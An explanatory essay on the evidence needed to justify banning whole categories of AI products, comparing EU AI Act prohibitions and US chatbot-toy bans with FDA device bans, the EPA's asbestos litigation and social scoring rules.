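# Evidence for banning whole categories of AI products

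## What a category ban is and what counts as evidence for it

A category ban is a rule against making, selling or using any product of a given kind, however carefully a manufacturer makes it. Governments have banned asbestos products, lie-detector tests in hiring and sets of small, powerful magnets this way, and since 2025 they have applied such bans to artificial intelligence. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits, among other practices, some kinds of social scoring and the use of software to infer employees' emotions. In December 2026 the EU added nudification apps, which make fake nude or sexual images of a real person without consent. New York and California have passed temporary bans on toys with a chatbot inside.

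A category ban removes good products along with bad ones, so it needs evidence about the whole category. If one talking bear tells a child how to light a match, that is a fault in one bear, and a government that wants to ban all talking bears needs evidence about talking bears in general. The evidentiary standard for the ban is how much evidence the government needs and what kind.

### Bans, recalls, age limits and licences

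A recall deals with one product. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for some AI systems, can withdraw a single system from the market or recall it under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act. The evidence in such a case concerns that system's faults, and a competitor's better system stays on sale.

Other rules forbid one use of a product and leave it legal elsewhere. In the summer of 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from communicating directly with clients in therapy, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The same language model may still help a pupil with homework. Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act works the same way. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act prohibits practices rather than technologies. A call centre may not monitor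 its staff with software that infers anger from a voice, but a clinic may use the same software for treatment. No improvement in the software would make the call centre's use legal, so for questions of evidence the rule counts as a category ban.

An age limit restricts the product to adults. New York did this in October 2026 with companion chatbots, which are conversational AI designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that a dozen features become illegal when the user is under 18. Under a licence, the product or use is illegal until an authority approves it case by case. The AI Act has something close to a licence for police use of live face recognition in public places, which is allowed only for a few listed purposes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial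 intelligence practices* (2025) explain that even then a court or an independent authority must normally agree beforehand.

A ban can be hard to distinguish from a safety requirement. The European rule on nudification bans outright any software whose intended purpose is to make fake intimate images. It covers other image generators only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the maker lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters on requests and outputs. The maker of a general image generator can therefore comply by having adequate safeguards, so only the rule for purpose-built apps is a category ban by the strict definition.

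### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence. It can fall on the maker or the regulator. For example, a drug company must show that a new medicine works before selling it, while a consumer agency must show that a chair already on sale is dangerous. If nobody knows whether a product is safe, the side with the burden loses.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Reasonable grounds for concern is a low standard, and a handful of credible reports of overheating batteries may be enough to justify an inspection. Most civil lawsuits use the balance of probabilities, so a person who sues over a burn must show that the battery more likely than not caused it. American courts require clear and convincing evidence to commit someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.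 People who object to a ban because nobody has "proved" harm often don't say which standard they mean, even though the choice can decide the argument.

Hazard and risk are also easy to confuse. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a bottle of bleach under the sink. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so a lock on the cupboard lowers the risk without changing the hazard. A committee of the California State Assembly, analysing an earlier version of that state's toy bill, cited toys that gave tips on finding knives and matches at home. Such an answer is a hazard, but its risk depends on how often toys give it and how often a child then gets hurt, which a test of a few toys can't establish. A laboratory can find a hazard in an afternoon, but measuring the risk usually means waiting until many people have used the product. That is a problem for a government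 that hopes to act before then.

New York's toy ban shows how the evidence needed changes once a ban is law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general sue on "evidence satisfactory to them" that a company has broken the ban or is about to. The court must then find that a violation took place, but it needs no proof that the toy injured anyone. The state has to show that the object is a children's toy, that it contains an AI companion, and that the company dealt in it. The legislature decided the question of harm for all such toys when it passed the bill, so any evidence of harm has to be considered at that stage.

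### Three grounds for a ban

A ban can be based on the claim that the product harms people, does not work as its maker says, or violates rights even when it works. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

To judge harm, a government needs to know how many people use the product, how many of them get hurt and how badly, and it needs some reason to think that the product caused the injuries. The best evidence compares users with similar people who do not use the product. Investigators can at least count the injuries from magnet sets and the victims of nudification apps, but whether companion chatbots cause psychological harm is itself in dispute.

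The case for the toy bans was more preliminary. The governor's office in New York relied on a consumer watchdog's tests of chatbot toys marketed to children aged 3 to 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). In California, the Assembly committee cited toys that had given sexually explicit advice and the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. It argued that the same technology was now going into toys. The tests are good evidence of what these toys can produce. The death is evidence of how severe the outcome might be, but it involved a teenager and a chatbot, and applying it to a young child with a talking doll requires a further assumption. None of this evidence shows how often children who own the toys are injured.

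The second ground is validity, meaning whether a product measures or does what its maker says it does. The evidence comes from testing the product on the sort of people who will be subject to it and comparing its answers with independently established facts. Emotion recognition is the main AI example. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, repeats EU lawmakers' concern that these systems are often unreliable and do not generalise well, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person does so differently from one moment to the next.

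Poor validity alone is a weak reason for a ban. Horoscopes are legal, and false-advertising rules can deal with many useless products. The argument is stronger when the buyer does not suffer from the product's mistakes. An employer chooses emotion-reading software, and workers are subject to its results, often without a real chance to refuse. The Bundesnetzagentur gives this imbalance of power as the reason for confining the ban to workplaces and education. An argument based on poor validity would also stop applying to any later system that passed the accuracy tests.

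A product can violate people's rights even when it is accurate. A database of faces taken indiscriminately from the internet becomes a greater threat to privacy the better it works, and a social score could be correct and still be an unfair reason to refuse someone a service. The evidence for a ban on these grounds is partly legal argument about which right is at stake and how far a government may limit it. It also includes facts about how organisations use the product, whether the people affected have consented or can avoid it, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

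The EU's lawmakers accepted that the nudification ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They justified the interference on the grounds that the ban aims to protect other people's rights and is narrow, covering only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent. They also cited psychological damage that may be lasting and abuse "at scale". The passages that give these reasons contain no count of victims and cite no studies.

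Many bans combine grounds in this way, and it helps to separate them before judging the evidence. The EU restricts live face recognition by the police partly because it intrudes on many people's private lives and partly because its errors can be more common for people of some ages, ethnicities or genders. More accurate cameras would address the errors but not people's feeling of being constantly watched, which they might make worse.

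### Agencies and legislatures

The amount of evidence a ban needs also depends on who adopts it. An agency has only the powers a legislature gives it, usually with conditions. In the United States, it must normally publish a proposed rule, take public comments and justify the final version on a written record. A manufacturer can then challenge the agency's reasoning in court as arbitrary or unsupported by the record, and the agency can lose because it did not adequately explain its decision, even if it was right about the danger.

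A legislature has far more freedom. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Courts are much stricter when a law restricts a constitutional right such as free speech, and a state may then have to show that the harm is real and that its law addresses it. The EU treaties require EU legislators to state their reasons, and the Court of Justice can annul a measure it finds disproportionate, though it gives legislators wide discretion in complicated matters.

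Legislatures adopted every AI ban in the table below, and none had to assemble the kind of record that an American safety agency needs. This complicates any comparison with earlier product bans, because a short list of reasons in a statute may mean that lawmakers had little evidence or only that they didn't have to write it down.

### The AI Act and the bans adopted so far

The AI Act has four tiers of risk. The top tier consists of the practices that Article 5 bans because lawmakers considered their risk to fundamental rights and EU values unacceptable. High-risk systems, the second tier, are legal if they meet set requirements; one example is software that helps the police judge whether someone will offend again. Systems in the third tier must be transparent, for example by telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The rest carry no obligations, though makers may follow voluntary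 codes. Most systems that escape Article 5 through one of its exceptions count as high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, a system just outside a ban faces few duties under the Act, although data-protection law still applies to it.

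The EU AI Act's eight original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, and two more followed on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 867* (California Legislature, 2026) on 10 September. The state senator who wrote the bill had presented it as a way to give lawmakers time to write rules. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a ban on the sale of AI-enabled children's toys on 24 November and complained of toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026).

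| Rule | Date | What it forbids | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | 2 February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Human dignity and autonomy; harm |
| Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | Exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same effects | Protection of vulnerable people; harm |
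| Article 5(1)(c) | 2 February 2025 | Social scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Dignity, equality, privacy |
| Article 5(1)(d) | 2 February 2025 | Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Fundamental rights, including the presumption of innocence |
| Article 5(1)(e) | 2 February 2025 | Building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Privacy; a feeling of mass surveillance |
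| Article 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Doubtful reliability; discrimination; imbalance of power |
| Article 5(1)(g) | 2 February 2025 | Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Dignity, privacy, non-discrimination |
| Article 5(1)(h) | 2 February 2025 | Police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with listed exceptions | Private life; constant surveillance; biased errors |
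| Article 5(1)(ba) | 2 December 2026 | Realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent | Dignity and privacy; psychological harm |
| Article 5(1)(bb) | 2 December 2026 | AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material | Safety and rights of children |
| California, SB 867 | Approved 10 September 2026 | Making and selling chatbot toys for children under 16, for four years | Possible harm to children; time to set standards |
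| New York, S.9408A | Signed 24 November 2026; applies from February 2027 | Making and selling any chatbot toy, for five years | Harmful and explicit conversations |

These rules differ greatly in how much the authorities enforcing them must prove, as AI toys show. The Bundesnetzagentur gives an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges as an example of what Article 5(1)(b) forbids. To act against it, a European authority would have to prove that this particular toy exploits children's age, distorts their behaviour and is at least reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. A toy with the same chatbot that did not encourage such behaviour would fall outside the prohibition. In New York both toys would be illegal, and the attorney general would not need to prove what either had told a child.

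It is still hard to know how strictly European authorities will read these conditions. They have been able to enforce Article 5 since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But in early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced a case.

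## What product law requires to be proved, from medical devices to asbestos

Two American statutes that let an agency ban a product are useful comparisons for AI. The medical device statute lets the regulator act before a device has hurt anyone. Until 2016, the toxic chemicals statute required so much of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that judges overturned most of its asbestos ban, although they agreed that asbestos causes cancer.

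### The test for banning a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ban a device that substantially deceives patients or other users, or one that poses an "unreasonable and substantial" risk of illness or injury. In either case, the agency must also find that a change in labelling cannot correct the problem. These grounds correspond to validity and harm, but there is no equivalent ground for rights, so the FDA could not ban an accurate and harmless device merely because it invades privacy.

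Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how the device benefits the patient. A one-in-a-hundred chance of infection may be acceptable for a heart valve but not for a cosmetic implant.

According to the FDA's *Medical Device Bans*, the agency can ban a device "without actual proof of illness or injury" if all the available data show that the device could pose the required degree of risk. The FDA may draw on reports of adverse events, the medical literature, outside experts, and comparisons with other treatments. It then publishes a proposed ban and takes comments for at least 30 days. If the danger is serious enough, the ban can take effect on the day it is proposed, before any comments are taken.

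Under a test like this, the consumer watchdog's experiments with chatbot toys would be important evidence, because potential harm is enough. The regulator would still have to explain why a warning on the box was inadequate.

The FDA has issued only three final device bans since Congress gave it the power in 1976. One likely reason is that makers of riskier devices need the agency's permission before selling them, so the FDA can stop many bad products without a ban.

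### Hair fibres, surgical gloves and shock devices

The first ban, in 1983, was on prosthetic hair fibres, which practitioners implanted in the scalps of balding people. Sellers had claimed the fibres were safe, effective and nearly painless. The FDA found that they neither stimulated hair growth nor concealed baldness, and that they could cause serious infections. The case was easy because a product with no benefit cannot justify much risk.

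Powdered surgical gloves worked, but the powder could inflame patients' airways and cause allergic reactions. When it got inside the body, scar tissue could form around it and complicate later surgery. The FDA also found that other gloves gave the same protection and dexterity without these risks, so surgeons lost very little when the ban took effect in January 2017. A warning label would not have done much to protect patients, because they don't choose the surgeon's gloves.

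The third ban, in 2020, was much more contentious. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts treats people with severe mental disabilities, some of whom bang their heads or bite themselves badly enough to cause brain injuries or blindness. Staff fitted some patients with electrodes and gave them a two-second shock by remote control when they did this. No other facility in the country used shocks for this purpose. The Center built the devices itself and used them on about a fifth of its patients at any given time.

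The FDA had evidence that the devices could cause pain, burns, depression, panic and worse self-injury, and studies of similar devices suggested a risk of post-traumatic stress. Some patients had trouble communicating pain or consent. The agency accepted that shocks could interrupt the behaviour immediately, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they reduced it in the long term.

The Center replied that it took patients whom nobody else had managed to treat. An expert panel the FDA convened in 2014 split closely over a ban but agreed unanimously that existing therapies could not adequately treat some of these patients, according to Li, Siddiqui and Gibbs, in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. Gibbs was one of the Center's lawyers, so their account is not neutral. Still, the panel's finding points to a real difference from the gloves, because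 the FDA could not offer an equally good substitute to the patients the panel described.

### A ban on one use

The FDA banned the devices only for treating self-injury and aggression. It did not ban the use of similar devices to help people quit smoking, which practitioners elsewhere were doing. The ban failed because it was limited to particular uses, although limiting a ban to match its evidence seems sensible.

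The Center and the families of its patients sued, in the first court challenge to any FDA device ban. In *The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. FDA* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them two to one on a single question of law. A 1997 provision bars the FDA from interfering with a doctor's authority to prescribe "any legally marketed device" for any condition. Because the shock devices were still legally marketed for smokers, doctors could use them for self-injury too. The FDA objected that it would be peculiar if it could ban a device completely but not partly. The majority answered that a greater power does not always include a lesser one. It did not rule on whether the evidence of harm was good enough.

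The dissenting judge, Sri Srinivasan, thought a tailored ban "eminently reasonable". The majority's reading gave the FDA an odd incentive to ban other uses as well, because it could not otherwise stop the one it considered dangerous. To justify the wider ban, it would have needed evidence that shocks used to treat smoking were also an unreasonable risk.

Congress changed the law in December 2022 to let the FDA ban a device for particular uses. The agency proposed its ban again on 26 March 2024. In May 2026, its list of device bans still showed the rule as only proposed, ten years after the first proposal.

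Most of the EU AI Act's prohibitions also forbid only certain uses of a product, but legislators wrote them, so they did not depend on the wording of a statute like the one that governs the FDA.

### Ten years of evidence on asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. People who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs). *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a history of the attempt to ban asbestos, recounts that scientists broadly agreed by the 1960s that it caused cancer.

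The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power to regulate chemicals already on the market if they presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Officials chose asbestos as a test case and announced in 1979 that they intended to regulate it. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies and held public meetings. In 1986 the EPA found the risk unreasonable and proposed several options, including staged bans and warning labels. It spent the next two years updating its data, taking comments and letting manufacturers cross-examine most of its witnesses.

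The final rule came in July 1989, when the record ran to 45,000 pages, according to Senator Max Baucus. The rule would have banned almost all asbestos products in three stages: flooring and clothing in 1990, most brakes in 1993 and the rest in 1996.

The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000 and cost between $450 million and $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. It also gave a lower figure of 148 lives, which discounts benefits by 3% for each year they are delayed. The cost per life saved therefore ranges from $2.2 million (the lowest cost and 202 lives) to $5.4 million (the highest cost and 148 lives).

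These averages hide enormous differences between products. The figures below come from *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit decision that reviewed the ban.

| Products banned | Lives saved | Cost, $ million | Cost per life saved, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rule | 148 or 202 | 450–800 | 2.2–5.4 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
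| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Roof shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

Brakes and similar parts accounted for more than 102 of the 148 discounted lives. Subtracting the costs of the five products in the table from the total leaves roughly $40 million to $90 million for all other products, including brakes. By that rough estimate, banning asbestos brakes would have cost less than $1 million per life saved. The EPA had a good case for banning brakes, but it put that ban in the same rule as a very expensive ban on shingles.

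The EPA replied that, for asbestos pipe and shingles, it had counted lives saved only until 2000, a period of thirteen years, and had listed any saved later as "unquantified benefits". The judges didn't accept this. They pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would still face the danger more than thirty years after the count ended. They wrote that an agency that stops counting early cannot use the uncounted lives as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

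If $5.4 million per life, the top of the range for the whole rule, is an acceptable price, the gasket ban would have needed to save 38 to 49 people at the same total cost, instead of 32. A longer count that included those later lives might well have reached that number. The pipe ban would have needed to save 24 to 42 people instead of 3.

### Why the court rejected most of the ban

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in October 1991. The Act required only "substantial evidence", which means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate and can be less than the balance of probabilities. The judges thought this was stricter than the test for most agency rules, but they still rejected several of the manufacturers' objections to the science and let the EPA treat all types of asbestos fibre as equally dangerous.

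The EPA lost because it had to prove more than that asbestos was dangerous. Under the Act, the EPA had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act also listed the available measures, from a total ban through bans on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping to notices and refunds for buyers. The court read this list as running from harshest to mildest, and ruled that the EPA should have started with the mildest measure, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a harsher one only if the milder one left too much risk.

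The agency had compared a world with no new regulation to a world with no asbestos. It considered five versions of the ban, but these differed only in their dates. It refused to estimate how many lives better workplace dust control would save, arguing that no level of exposure was known to be safe, so any measure short of a ban would leave some risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked the agency to eliminate all risk.

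The comparison can change the result a great deal, even for brakes. Manufacturers argued that stricter controls could cut workplace exposure by as much as 90%. If they were right, and deaths fell in proportion, controls alone would save about 92 of the 102 lives. A ban would then save only about 10 more, and those 10 lives would have to justify its extra cost. The court said it would have been tempted to side with the EPA on brakes if the dispute had only been about such figures, but the agency hadn't done the calculation.

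The EPA also doubted that employers would follow stricter workplace rules or that other agencies would enforce them. The judges told it to assume reasonable enforcement. That assumption is debatable, since safety rules protect workers only if employers follow them, but without it an agency could justify almost any ban by predicting that the government would not enforce less strict rules.

The other large gap in the evidence was the safety of substitutes. The court thought a ban looked reasonable for new cars, most of which already had brakes without asbestos. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and they might stop less well with replacement parts made of something else. An engineer who worked on a study the EPA had commissioned warned that deaths from skidding could outnumber the lives saved from cancer. The study itself concluded only that more research was needed. The EPA went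 ahead without finding out whether the warning was right, on the grounds that another agency would soon regulate the substitute brakes.

Asbestos pipe raised much the same problem. A likely replacement was PVC, which factories make from vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. The EPA expected the asbestos pipe ban to save about three lives in thirteen years, but in a separate proceeding it had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as twenty cancer deaths a year. Those estimates were reason enough to examine the risk of switching to PVC. They don't show that the ban would have killed people, because tighter controls on PVC plants might have removed most of the risk, and many of those plants made things other than pipe. The court required the agency to address credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous, but not to test every possible substitute.

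The EPA also made a procedural error. After the hearings had ended, it added exposure estimates extrapolated from similar kinds of work, which raised the estimated number of lives the gasket ban would save from about 7 to 32. The new estimates relied on a figure of more than 50,000 exposed workers, although the agency had earlier put the number installing and removing gaskets at 768. There may have been a good explanation for the difference, but manufacturers had no chance to ask for one.

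A few parts of the ban survived. The EPA could still prohibit both new uses of asbestos and asbestos products that companies had stopped making, importing or processing by July 1989. Products still in trade, including brakes, pipe and shingles, stayed legal.

The court came close to saying that it would have upheld a narrower rule, banning asbestos in new cars' brakes, if the EPA had first considered milder measures. The EPA lost partly because it had not considered limiting its ban to particular uses, which the Act expressly allowed. The device law as it stood in 2020 did not expressly allow such limited bans, and the FDA lost because it had confined its ban to one use.

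### The 2016 amendment and the ban of 2024

When Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, it dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering "costs or other nonrisk factors". The agency considers costs and substitutes only later, when it chooses what to do about the risk.

In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos. The rule covers sheet gaskets, brake blocks for oil rigs, replacement car brakes, and the asbestos diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Companies have between several months and several years to stop, depending on the use. The EPA began reconsidering the rule in 2025 but stopped that July, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026).

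The ban is still in force, though no court has examined the evidence for it. Chemical companies' associations argued that it went too far. A steelworkers' union and several health groups argued that it left out other fibres and uses and did too little for some workers. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule injured it or its members. A firefighters' union, for instance, cited data showing that firefighters have twice the general population's rate of mesothelioma. Gelman reports that the court considered the claim of increased risk too speculative.

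A court ruling on the EPA's 2024 rule for methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, better shows how much the amendment changed. The rule prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the whole rule, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the court found the agency's risk assessment arbitrary, unsupported by substantial evidence and inconsistent with the Act's requirement to use the best available science. The court also held that the EPA cannot play down information in its own record without a robust justification.

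So the EPA no longer has to start with the mildest measure and work upwards, but it can still lose in court over its estimate of the risk. The judges in the chrysotile case mentioned the solvent ruling but declined to discuss what it would mean for future challenges. Nobody can say with confidence that the asbestos ban would have survived if they had ruled on its merits.

### Whether demanding tests paralyse regulators

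In 1991 the Fifth Circuit argued that bans should be hard to justify because banning almost any product would prevent some harm. If evidence of that were enough, an agency could ban nearly anything. The judges calculated that Americans could expect more than a dozen deaths from swallowed toothpicks over thirteen years, more than twice the number that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

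The judges' comparison with toothpick deaths is a little unfair to the EPA, because the agency's count left out every life the asbestos ban would save after 2000. But the judges were right that a ban has to be compared with the alternatives. Evidence that a product is dangerous isn't enough to justify banning it if a milder rule would prevent most of the same deaths, or if a substitute would cause as many.

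Cost is more controversial. Many people are uncomfortable with the idea that a life can be too expensive to save, but the EPA was already acting on it. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* examined the agency's past decisions and found that it was more likely to choose standards that saved more lives and less likely to choose those that cost more. The usual defence of weighing cost is that the same money could save more people elsewhere. That is a good argument about a health ministry's budget but a weaker one about a ban, because a builder who is spared the cost of replacing asbestos shingles does not spend the savings on saving lives elsewhere.

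Critics object that tests like these stop regulators from acting at all. If a ten-year proceeding and a 45,000-page record could not get rid of asbestos, they saw little hope of banning a chemical with less evidence against it. The EPA did not reissue the ban, and it never again tried to prohibit an existing chemical under the original Act. The product usually stays on sale while an agency gathers evidence, so any delay favours the manufacturer.

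Delay matters even more for products that change quickly. Asbestos pipe was much the same in 1989 as in 1979, so the early studies were still relevant when the rule came out. An agency that took ten years to decide on companion chatbots would be ruling on products that no longer existed.

Rothschild cites an estimate that asbestos still kills more than 40,000 Americans a year. Most of those deaths can't be blamed on the 1991 ruling, because the diseases take decades to develop and the EPA's rule would have stopped new products without removing the asbestos already in buildings.

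After working in the agency's archives, Rothschild also disputes the critics' claim that the requirement to weigh costs doomed the ban. The EPA had spent years arguing with the White House budget office about whether the EPA or the workplace safety agency should deal with asbestos, and it had refused to quantify many of the health benefits. She argues that the EPA could have justified the ban with information it already had. She therefore thinks Democrats in Congress made a bad bargain in 2016, when they accepted tighter limits on state chemical laws in return for removing costs from the risk decision.

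The calculations above partly support her on brakes and gaskets, but justifying a ban on pipe and shingles would have required far larger benefits than the EPA had counted. Her warning that the amendment left the underlying problems in place also looks stronger after the solvent ruling, in which the judges faulted the risk assessment itself. But a legal test can discourage an agency even if a better-prepared agency could have passed it. After losing a case that had taken more than a decade, the EPA had good reason to doubt that another attempt would be worth the time.

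The record of device bans suggests that the legal test only partly explains why bans are rare. The FDA can ban a device without proof of injury, and the only milder measure it has to rule out is a change of label, yet it has completed three bans in fifty years. It lost the only one that anyone challenged in court, for reasons unrelated to how much evidence it had.

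## Banning on grounds of rights, as with social scoring and some companion robots

Legislators can ban a product simply because it violates people's rights, though the FDA and the EPA cannot. Most of Article 5 of the EU AI Act rests on that ground. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe the banned practices as ones that violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". On this view, a ban doesn't require counting victims first, just as a landlord who hides a camera in a tenant's bathroom wrongs the tenant even if the tenant never finds out.

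A ban on grounds of rights still needs evidence. Legislators need some reason to think that people engage in the practice or soon will, or the ban will achieve nothing. They have to define the practice without including harmless things that resemble it. They also have to show that the practice infringes the right they name, which is easier for a hidden camera than for social scoring.

### What counts as social scoring

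Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating some of them worse as a result. Banks and insurers routinely do something similar, so Article 5(1)(c) sets several conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them.

The ban on social scoring applies only if somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system. The system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, which normally excludes a one-off rating, and it must do so based on their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The score must then lead to worse treatment that either happens in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

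One of the Commission's examples of a banned practice is a town scoring its residents' trustworthiness. The score falls if they do too little volunteering, return library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day. The town then withdraws benefits from low scorers and watches them more closely. The practice is illegal because losing a benefit is far out of proportion to returning a book late.

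Ordinary credit scoring stays legal under the ban on social scoring. A lender may use an applicant's income, expenses and debts to decide whether to offer a loan, provided it follows consumer law. But a credit agency would break the ban if it used unrelated personal characteristics to decide who could have a housing loan. An insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding, but it may not use unrelated spending data from a customer's bank to set the price of life insurance.

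Authorities do not have to prove that a social score harmed anyone. Under the guidelines, singling people out for extra fraud inspections is enough, even if the inspections do them no particular damage. The guidelines also accept a "plausible causal link" between the score and bad treatment before any harm has occurred, if the system is intended to produce such treatment or capable of it. An authority can therefore stop a seller before any customer uses the system. This standard could also apply too broadly, because someone could misuse almost any score.

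The guidelines put much of the burden of proof on companies and public bodies. When an authority checks a scoring system, its provider and its user must show that the practice is legitimate, that the data are relevant and lawfully collected, and that any bad treatment is justified. By contrast, the EPA itself had to make the case against asbestos. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

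### The Commission's case for the ban

The European Commission proposed the ban on social scoring in April 2021, in a narrower form that covered only scoring by or for public authorities. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) argued that scoring citizens on a mass scale would unduly restrict their rights and conflict with democracy, freedom and equality before the law. It noted that more than 60 campaign groups, the Commission's own expert group and the European Parliament had all asked for a ban. A footnote named China's planned social credit system, a system in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, and the Dutch system SyRI.

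Requests for a ban are evidence that people object to a practice, but they are little evidence of what it does. The Commission had much better evidence in SyRI, a system the Dutch authorities used to identify people who might be abusing the welfare system. A court found that SyRI was opaque and unduly interfered with the right to private life.

The guidelines later added other European examples, including a system for profiling unemployed people that Poland abandoned after a ruling that it was unconstitutional. Another of the Commission's examples resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In it, a tax authority looks for fraud using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops families' benefits and drives many of them into severe hardship.

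Critics of the ban can also point out that existing law was able to deal with some of these cases. The Future of Privacy Forum describes another Dutch system, which tax officials used to record signs of fraud. The data protection authority found it unlawful because the officials had no legal basis for processing the data. Supporters of the ban can reply that such rulings came only after officials had used the systems on real people.

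The Commission had little evidence of how common the problem was. In its assessment, it conceded that the risks to fundamental rights were difficult to quantify. When discussing which systems to treat as high-risk, it added that "robust and representative evidence" of harm from AI was scarce, because nobody had the data or good monitoring methods.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), the Commission's own reviewer of impact assessments, gave an earlier draft a negative opinion. It asked for a "firm justification" of how the Commission had chosen the four practices it wanted to ban, and for possible alternatives. The Board approved a revised version in March 2021, and its remaining criticisms were about costs.

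A table attached to that opinion lists the costs and benefits of the whole proposal. Meeting the requirements for high-risk systems would initially cost a business €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with further costs later. The benefit of "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" is listed as "not quantifiable", with a note that the economic value of avoiding violations of rights is impossible to calculate.

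The judges in the asbestos case would probably have objected to that entry, since they refused to let the EPA rely on benefits it had not counted. But the EPA could have counted those benefits, whereas there is no comparable method for measuring how much a family benefits when the tax office doesn't treat them as suspects because of their nationality.

The Commission also treated similar practices differently, which is a more serious weakness. Campaigners had asked it to ban predictive policing and the use of AI to allocate social security as well. It refused, arguing that these uses could be beneficial and that rules on accuracy, transparency and human oversight could make them acceptable. When it argued for banning social scoring, it did not consider whether the same safeguards would work there.

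Legislators later extended the scoring ban to private companies and added a ban on predicting crimes from profiling or personality traits alone, although the Commission had rejected a ban on individual risk assessments in criminal law. The argument from rights did not determine exactly what to ban, and officials and legislators chose differently.

### What China's social credit system does

Many people who fear social scoring have China in mind. In 2018 the US vice president, Mike Pence, called its social credit system "Orwellian" and said it was meant to control virtually every part of human life. Horsley replied in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* that the system did not exist in the form people usually described.

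Later research supports Horsley. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found no single score for citizens and no plan to create one. The system is a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local schemes that help the government enforce existing laws. It mainly targets companies, and for individuals it deals largely with unpaid debts.

MERICS found that authorities in 28 cities the Chinese government had chosen as models had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' population. Between 70% and 90% of the blacklistings were for failing to pay loans or court-ordered fines despite being able to. The penalties can be harsh, such as a ban on buying plane tickets, but according to Verfassungsblog, a legal website, this sort of penalty is essentially unique to the courts' blacklist.

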